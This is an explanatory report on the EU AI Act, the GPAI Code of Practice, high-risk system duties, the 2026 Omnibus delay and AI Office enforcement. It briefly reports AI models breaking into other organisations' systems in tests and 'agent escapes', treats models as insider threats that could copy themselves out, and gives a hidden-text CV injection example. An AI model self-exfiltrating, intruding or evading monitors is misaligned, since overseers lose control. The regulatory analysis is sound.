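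The security rules are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer must state which attackers it intends to keep out, including at least company insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but it also covers other attackers the developer should expect. A developer of a very capable model would find it hard to argue that it did not expect attacks from intelligence services.

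The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and regular attempts to break in as a test of security. The developer must also treat the model as a possible insider threat and isolate it so it cannot copy itself out. A developer can replace many of the listed measures with others that serve the same purpose. The security rules do not apply to models less capable than a model whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

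### The report to the AI Office

The developer must give the AI Office access to a Safety and Security Model Report by the day the model is released. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report also contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. The samples help the AI Office check whether the developer has interpreted the scores correctly.

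The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the example, the latest date would be about 22 September. The developer would still have to send an interim report promptly, with its reasons for releasing the model.

Under the Code, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, whereas a drug maker needs a licence before it can sell a drug. The AI Office may therefore still be reading the report when millions of people are already using the model.

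The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a major new capability. For its most capable models, it must normally also update the report every six months. The public sees much less, because the Code requires the developer to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, although AI Frontiers presents publication as a firm requirement. The developer can also remove sensitive commercial information.

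### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The time limit for an initial report depends on the type of harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
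| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If a hospital patient dies after following a chatbot's advice and the developer learns of this three weeks later, it has ten days from then. The drafters seem to have considered how fast harm can spread, as well as how bad it is, when they ordered the deadlines.

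The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. Until the developer resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, including an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code sets no separate deadline for near misses, but one can require the developer to update its model report.

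### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 28 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor measure of how many developers follow the safety chapter. The experts who wrote the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it.

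xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission's list gives no reason for its choice.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. The law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) dates the refusal to 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, and Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Meta had still not signed by the end of July 2026. According to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that go beyond the Act. He has a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 requires evaluations but does not explicitly require outsiders to run them. However, refusing the Code does not free Meta from its duties under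 the Act.

No major Chinese developer is on the list either.

### How the Code compares with what developers already did

Much of the procedure was familiar to the largest developers, several of which had published safety frameworks before the Code existed. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from companies' public documents that related to each safety measure in the third draft. These passages can show that a measure has a precedent in the industry, but not that a company did what it wrote or that its practice would satisfy the final Code, which differs from the draft.

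AI Frontiers found larger gaps when the final text came out. No company's framework fully covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation and was incomplete on cyber offence, while Meta's left out loss of control. The Code also requires companies to compare test scores with capability thresholds and to estimate how likely and severe the resulting harm would be, but they tended to do only the first.

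In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight developers with the Code. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists published frameworks from five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none from the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Meta rejected the Code and still has a safety procedure, though the AI Office may have more trouble comparing that procedure with the others. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) uses the same five frameworks to compare how companies decide whether to release a model and who is responsible for its risks.

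To compare developers' testing, the Future of Life Institute looked at one model from each. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 flexible limits on the amount of text it could produce in cyber tests, and reported results over five attempts in some CBRN tests. Both practices help avoid an artificially low score. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) makes a similar comparison for outside evaluators. These comparisons rely on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little will look worse than it is.

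Since then, at least one signatory has made the comparison itself. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). It did so just before the Commission could start imposing fines, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement gives companies a reason to explain their practices.

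### Should companies set their own limits?

Under the Code, two developers could test equally capable models, find the same danger and reach opposite decisions because they had set different risk limits. AI Frontiers argues that regulators should eventually set explicit limits, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying, and companies cannot choose a looser limit for their own aircraft.

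The same article accepts that regulators would struggle to set such limits for every AI risk now, because the methods for managing these risks are immature. Aviation authorities can learn from decades of flights and accidents, but nobody has comparable data on how often a chatbot's advice leads to a biological attack. Regulators would gain little from a precise limit if they couldn't measure whether a model meets it.

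Making companies write down their limits still has some value. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk clarifies the debate and forces people to decide how much risk they will tolerate. If a company tells the AI Office in March what it would consider too dangerous, it will find it harder to change its mind in August, when its model is ready and a competitor has just released one. It can change the limit, but it must record how and why and give the AI Office the new version.

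The drafters have not answered the objection directly. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that theyFaced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say whether self-set limits were among them. They still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. The Commission could use these reviews to add common limits as measurement improves.

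## What does EU law require of high-risk systems, and when will it apply?

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU will have to reduce the system's risks, check its data for bias, keep records, let people override it and show, usually through the company's own assessment, that it complies with the AI Act. None of these duties applies yet. For many systems, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before that date. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

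In the example of the supermarket chain that uses hiring software to choose cashiers, the supermarket is the deployer and the software's provider is a small firm, the toolmaker. The software reads CVs and ranks applicants. The toolmaker doesn't train its own AI model but pays a large developer, the model company, for access to a general-purpose one.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what people use it for.

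The product route covers an AI system if it is a product regulated by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices.

The AI Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarified that a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger therefore qualifies, but software that only decides which lift answers a call does not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone. The Omnibus also stopped the high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery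 law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission can add a use within these areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed, but adding a ninth area would need new legislation.

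The CV tool is high-risk by this route because Annex III includes software for selecting job applicants.

### When a listed use is exempt

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it has no real influence on a decision. The exemption applies if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

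A program that only converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify for the exemption. The toolmaker's product would not, because ranking applicants involves profiling them, and the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The original Omnibus proposal dropped the registration duty, but negotiators restored it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final text shortened the registration form.

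The Commission's draft guidelines on classification give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The law firm Gowling WLG says that the exemption is narrow under the draft, and that a company cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules. If the toolmaker sold its CV reader and its scoring software separately, it would still have to assess them together.

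The Act required the Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

### What the toolmaker must build into the system

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for the system itself. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

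*Risk management* (Article 9) continues for as long as the system is in use. The toolmaker must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse it can reasonably expect. The tool might, for example, mark down applicants with career breaks, many of whom are women who stopped work to raise children. A likely misuse is a manager rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs.

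The toolmaker must design out such risks as far as it can, control what remains, and give its customers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, so that it can't choose a standard to fit the results. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't say how much risk that is. The Code of Practice also leaves model developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

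*Data* used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (Article 10). It must also suit the place where customers will use the system. For example, CVs from Californian software engineers would be poor test data for a system that screens applicants for checkout jobs in Poland.

The toolmaker has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and correct them. To check whether the tool treats ethnic groups equally, the toolmaker may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to process. The Act allows this if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic CVs, would not work. The toolmaker must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It can't run the same checks on the data used to train the general-purpose model, because it has never seen most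 of that data.

*Technical documentation* (Article 11) must be ready before the system goes on sale, and the provider must keep it for ten years after that. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option to firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue (The Decoder, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*).

*Logging* (Article 12) means the system automatically records events while it runs. If a rejected applicant complains in March about a decision made in January, the logs should help an investigator work out what the tool did. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

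*Transparency* (Article 13) here means transparency towards the deployer. The toolmaker's instructions must state what the tool is for, how accurate it is and what could make it less reliable. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the tool works for particular groups of people.

Article 14, on *human oversight*, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. People must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. The toolmaker might show recruiters the reasons for each score, not just a ranking. But a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 900 applications will probably still follow the ranking, and no design can entirely prevent that.

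High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of *accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity* (Article 15), but the Act does not specify a figure. They must also resist manipulation. For instance, a job applicant could use white text to hide an instruction in a CV for the model to rank them first.

### How the toolmaker shows that it complies

Article 17 also requires the toolmaker to have a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures that cover, among other things, how the company designs and tests its products, manages data, reports serious incidents and divides responsibility among its managers and staff. A ten-person firm's system can be simpler than a multinational's, but it has to provide the same level of protection.

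Before it can sell the tool, the firm must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the requirements. For a CV tool, the firm does this itself and doesn't need an authority's approval. It checks its quality management against Article 17 and its documentation against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also found on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in the EU database. If the firm later makes an unplanned change that affects compliance, or changes what the tool is for, it must repeat the assessment.

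Some systems need a check by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The Omnibus confirms that, among the Annex III uses, this currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of biometric systems can choose to assess their own systems instead if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards.

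The recitals of the 2024 Act explain why most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but these systems pose different risks, so lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least for an initial phase. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the self-assessed uses without a new law.

Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids a queue for the few qualified assessors, but it lets the toolmaker judge its own product. It is also a little odd that software affecting thousands of people's chances of getting a job needs no outside check, when a lift must have one before anyone rides in it. By contrast, the Code of Practice normally calls for developers of the most capable models to bring in external evaluators.

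The assessment of AI in a regulated product becomes part of the assessment the product already needs. A notified body that examines a medical device would also examine the AI in it. The Omnibus lets existing bodies do this under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do so only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

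### What harmonised standards do

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" leave a small company to work out much of what the law requires. A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that turns such words into concrete steps. A European standards organisation writes it at the Commission's request. For a CV tool, the standard might explain how to measure whether men and women with similar experience get similar scores, and how many CVs a reliable test needs.

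Following a standard is voluntary. But once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

A provider without a standard has to choose its own methods and be ready to defend them. If it chooses wrongly, it may have to redesign a finished product. The Commission can adopt *common specifications* where standards are missing, and these serve much the same purpose, but the Omnibus also cites their delay as a reason for postponing the rules.

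### What the supermarket must do

The supermarket has fewer duties than the toolmaker, but they last as long as it uses the tool. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people with real authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative. It might break this rule by having the tool rank applicants against a job description that asks for "a young team player".

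If the supermarket has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the supermarket must stop using the tool and inform its maker or distributor, as well as the authorities. It must also report serious incidents. These include injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination against applicants could count.

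An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. It must also tell applicants that such a system is helping to decide about them. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, they can complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision. That explanation could be difficult to give if the employer knows only that the tool gave someone 61 points out of 100.

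Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. A town council that used the same tool to hire clerks would have to do this, and so would a bank that used AI to decide who gets a loan, but the supermarket would not.

### How the duties connect to the model company

The toolmaker is responsible for the whole system, including a model it didn't build, so it needs to know how that model behaves. The Act gives it two ways to find out.

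The model company, as a provider of general-purpose AI, already owes the toolmaker basic information, but the obligation is the same whether the toolmaker is building a CV tool or a recipe assistant.

For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires the toolmaker and the model company to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the toolmaker needs to comply fully. The Omnibus added AI models to this provision by name and made breaches punishable by fines. That should help a small firm, which would otherwise have little bargaining power against one of the world's largest technology companies.

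The two duties are less consistent for open-source models. An open-source developer does not have to supply the basic information unless its model poses systemic risk. But Article 25(4) exempts only open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models", so it seems to require an agreement even when a toolmaker has only downloaded the model and may be unknown to the developer.

Companies can also change roles. Under Article 25(1), the supermarket would become the provider, with all of the provider's duties, if it sold the tool under its own name or substantially modified it. The same would happen if it gave a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. For example, if its personnel department set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants instead of buying the CV tool, the supermarket would become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising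 it.

The chatbot's original provider would have to give the supermarket documentation, details of known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, so many providers will probably include one. The supermarket would then have a provider's duties without much of the information it needed to fulfil them.

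Who supervises the CV tool also depends on who builds it. A national authority supervises the toolmaker, but the AI Office would be in charge if the model company made and sold the same tool itself.

### How the AI Omnibus moved the dates

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

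| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns companies against seeing the Omnibus as a general pause. The bans on certain uses and the rules for GPAI models stayed in force. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.

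### Was the delay justified?

The European Parliament and Council said that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. They argued that companies could not reasonably comply without this support, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the aim was to have the supporting tools ready first and that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted by The Decoder, considered the delay inevitable because the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet.

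The strongest objections concern systems that companies sell before the new dates. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" in an interview reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He argued that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those would otherwise face the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that hiring software sold before December 2027, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, expected that a large share of high-risk systems would never have to comply.

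The loophole was already in the 2024 Act, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to use it for Annex III systems. The Omnibus also makes clear that one sale before the requirements apply is enough to qualify. If the toolmaker sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to thousands of employers without meeting the high-risk requirements.

How long the exemption lasts will depend on the product. A machine can stay unchanged for decades, but a CV tool relies on a model that its developer may retire within a few years. Replacing the model could well count as a significant change, although the Act does not settle this. Until the model is replaced, the toolmaker would have a reason to avoid improvements, including ones that made the tool fairer. The Act's bans would still protect applicants, as would discrimination and data protection law.

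Lawmakers could have postponed the rules and still set a later date for existing systems to comply, so the case for more time does not explain why older systems should be permanently exempt. They set such dates for two other groups. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they went on sale, and older general-purpose AI models have until August 2027. Lawmakers set no deadline for older hiring software used by private employers.

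Critics also question who shaped the Omnibus. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Companies therefore appear to have had much better access than these organisations, but the standards were late regardless of who lobbied for a delay.

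By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real. This understates the change for machinery makers, who now get rules through their own sector's law, but it is largely true for the toolmaker. It has 16 more months and some simpler paperwork, and then has to meet almost the same requirements.

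The new dates are also fixed, so the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have the supporting material in place "in due time", but some of the Commission's deadlines are tight. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which would leave the toolmaker three months to apply it.

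## How does the EU enforce the Act?

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information from a developer, test its model, order changes to the model or its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In early December, the office was still at the stage of demanding information.

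The office prefers to begin with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff discuss with a provider how to assess and reduce a model's risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has held such talks since 2025 and can use its formal powers when talks are not enough. It can't yet use those powers on most models released before August 2025, which have a later deadline. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, therefore advises companies to work out which of their models the office can already examine.

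### Requesting information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any other information needed to check compliance. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of possible fines.

This power takes the least effort to use, and the others depend on it, because the office can hardly decide what to test without knowing what the developer has already tested. But the answers come from the company under scrutiny, and a document can describe a test in detail without showing whether the company ran it properly.

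### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or if the office's Scientific Panel has warned of a systemic risk. Christoph explains that the Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

The Commission gets access to a model by issuing a decision that sets a deadline and specifies the tools and conditions. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a set of rules in force since 10 August, lets evaluators ask for the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model, and for permission to inspect and change the model's state while they use it. They can have as much access as the provider's own employees, or more.

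The provider must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. Where necessary, the Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' questions and train the model to answer those questions well without making it any safer.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one during at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the provider clearly shows that the expert does not meet the criteria.

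These checks could be awkward in practice because qualified evaluators are scarce and developers already need them under the Code of Practice. The best candidates to test a model for the Commission may have recently tested that model, or a competitor's, under contract with the developer. The rules don't automatically exclude such people, but the Commission would have to explain why it trusts them.

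### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk. In the most extreme case, it can make the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A recall would achieve little if the provider had already published the model's weights.

A provider can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, such as cutting off a model's internet access during tests. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law.

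In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm, for instance to health, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law. These can include keeping a model off the market. This is the closest the EU comes to being able to stop a launch, but the office would have to learn of the danger in time, perhaps before it receives the developer's report on the model.

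### Fines and the provider's rights

Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a model provider:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The maximum fine is the fixed sum for companies with a turnover below €500 million and the percentage for those above it. The fixed sum can be harsh on a small company. For the first company in the table, €15 million is 15% of a year's turnover. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The maximum percentage is lower than the 4% under the EU's data protection law and the 6% under the Digital Services Act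 (DSA), its law on online platforms.

The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Christoph puts the maximum fine at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq puts it at the full 3% or €15 million. Mondaq is probably right, because it traces the lower figures to Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and notified bodies. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the difference would be €800 million.

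Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, although it can ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. Once the provider has the findings, it can ask for access to the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with trade secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the other documents in full, but may not share the contents with the provider. This lets them check the evidence without revealing a competitor's secrets to their client. Neither the provider nor its outside advisers can see the Commission's internal documents.

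The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period. If it finds no reason for a fine, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if, for example, the provider supplied misleading information or broke a binding commitment.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests.

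The later date most likely refers to the announcement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, and the Commission confirmed them to the press on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen later divided them into two groups, as the Polish broadcaster reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*:

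| Recipients | What the office asked about |
|---|---|
| About 10 developers of the most advanced models | Security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release |
| About 20 other companies | Compliance with copyright law, and the data used for training |

Mondaq says that the second group alone had more than 30 members, but it probably confused the group's size with the total. According to Mondaq, the companies in the second group had not published the required summary of their training data or taken part in the office's informal talks. A year after the duty to publish the summary began, the office was still asking many providers for one of the simplest documents the Act requires.

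The questions to the first group were more technical. The office asked, for instance, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. It also sent guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that evaluating them takes a great deal of expertise and enough time.

The requests to model providers were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient, because a company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, although a false reply can lead to a fine. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding and says the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring one.

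### What followed up to December

The Commission did not name any recipients at first. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the two companies had already given the office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

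The companies replied, and the office was still analysing their answers when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It also asked what the companies had since changed in their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

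Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission the overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

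### Who does the testing

The AI Office had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Not all of them supervise models, because the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 worked only on the ten or so developers of the most advanced models, about four people would monitor each one.

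The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, whose work includes model testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced his appointment but did not state the office's budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the projected budget and staffing inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models alone by 2030, more than the whole office employs now.

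Contractors can fill some of the gaps in the European Commission's technical capacity. The Commission has invited companies to bid for technical work on AI safety, including a separate contract for evaluating AI agents. Evaluating agents requires specialists because agents act through other software, and testers have to build a realistic environment for them to act in.

The Scientific Panel gives the office access to 60 independent experts, mostly academics. The European Commission appoints them for two years at a time, with no more than three from any one country. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and the Commission can appoint them to test a model without a separate call for candidates. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The office can therefore ask some of the drafters what they intended, although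 they may be less critical of text they wrote themselves.

The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must identify the provider, set out the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model, require measures or designate the model as posing systemic risk. The panel can also ask for information if a third of its members (20 people) support the request.

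An alert allows the Commission to act but doesn't force it to. Still, a warning from dozens of well-known researchers would be hard to ignore, especially if the model later caused harm. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed self-improving AI and how far people can still monitor models.

### What national authorities supervise

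Most companies that sell or use AI systems will deal with a national authority instead of the AI Office. In the CV tool example, this applies to both the supermarket and the toolmaker. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for AI used by the EU's own institutions.

The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for two kinds of system. The first is a system made by the same company, or group of companies, as the model inside it, so the office supervises both an AI developer's own chatbot and the model that powers it. The second is AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For both kinds, Article 75a allows the office to inspect a company's premises and interview people during the inspection. This puts the most widely used products under one regulator but gives a small office more work.

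Many governments have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank for this figure. The figure is a rough measure of preparation, since a government could have chosen its authorities without notifying the Commission of a contact point.

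The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the remaining states until December 2027 to prepare to enforce them. But the bans on certain uses and the transparency rules already apply, so if a small Spanish firm passes off its chatbot as human, the Spanish authorities have to deal with it now. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, national authorities can ask the Scientific Panel for help, but they still have to notice the problem and make the request.

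Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems, which vary with the type of breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the transparency rules or, once they apply, the high-risk rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading a national authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% |

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's highest maximum fine is for banned practices, which are harmful uses of AI such as social scoring. That maximum is more than twice what a model provider can face under Article 101 for failing to manage the risks of a frontier model. The difference reflects the law's original focus on how people use AI.

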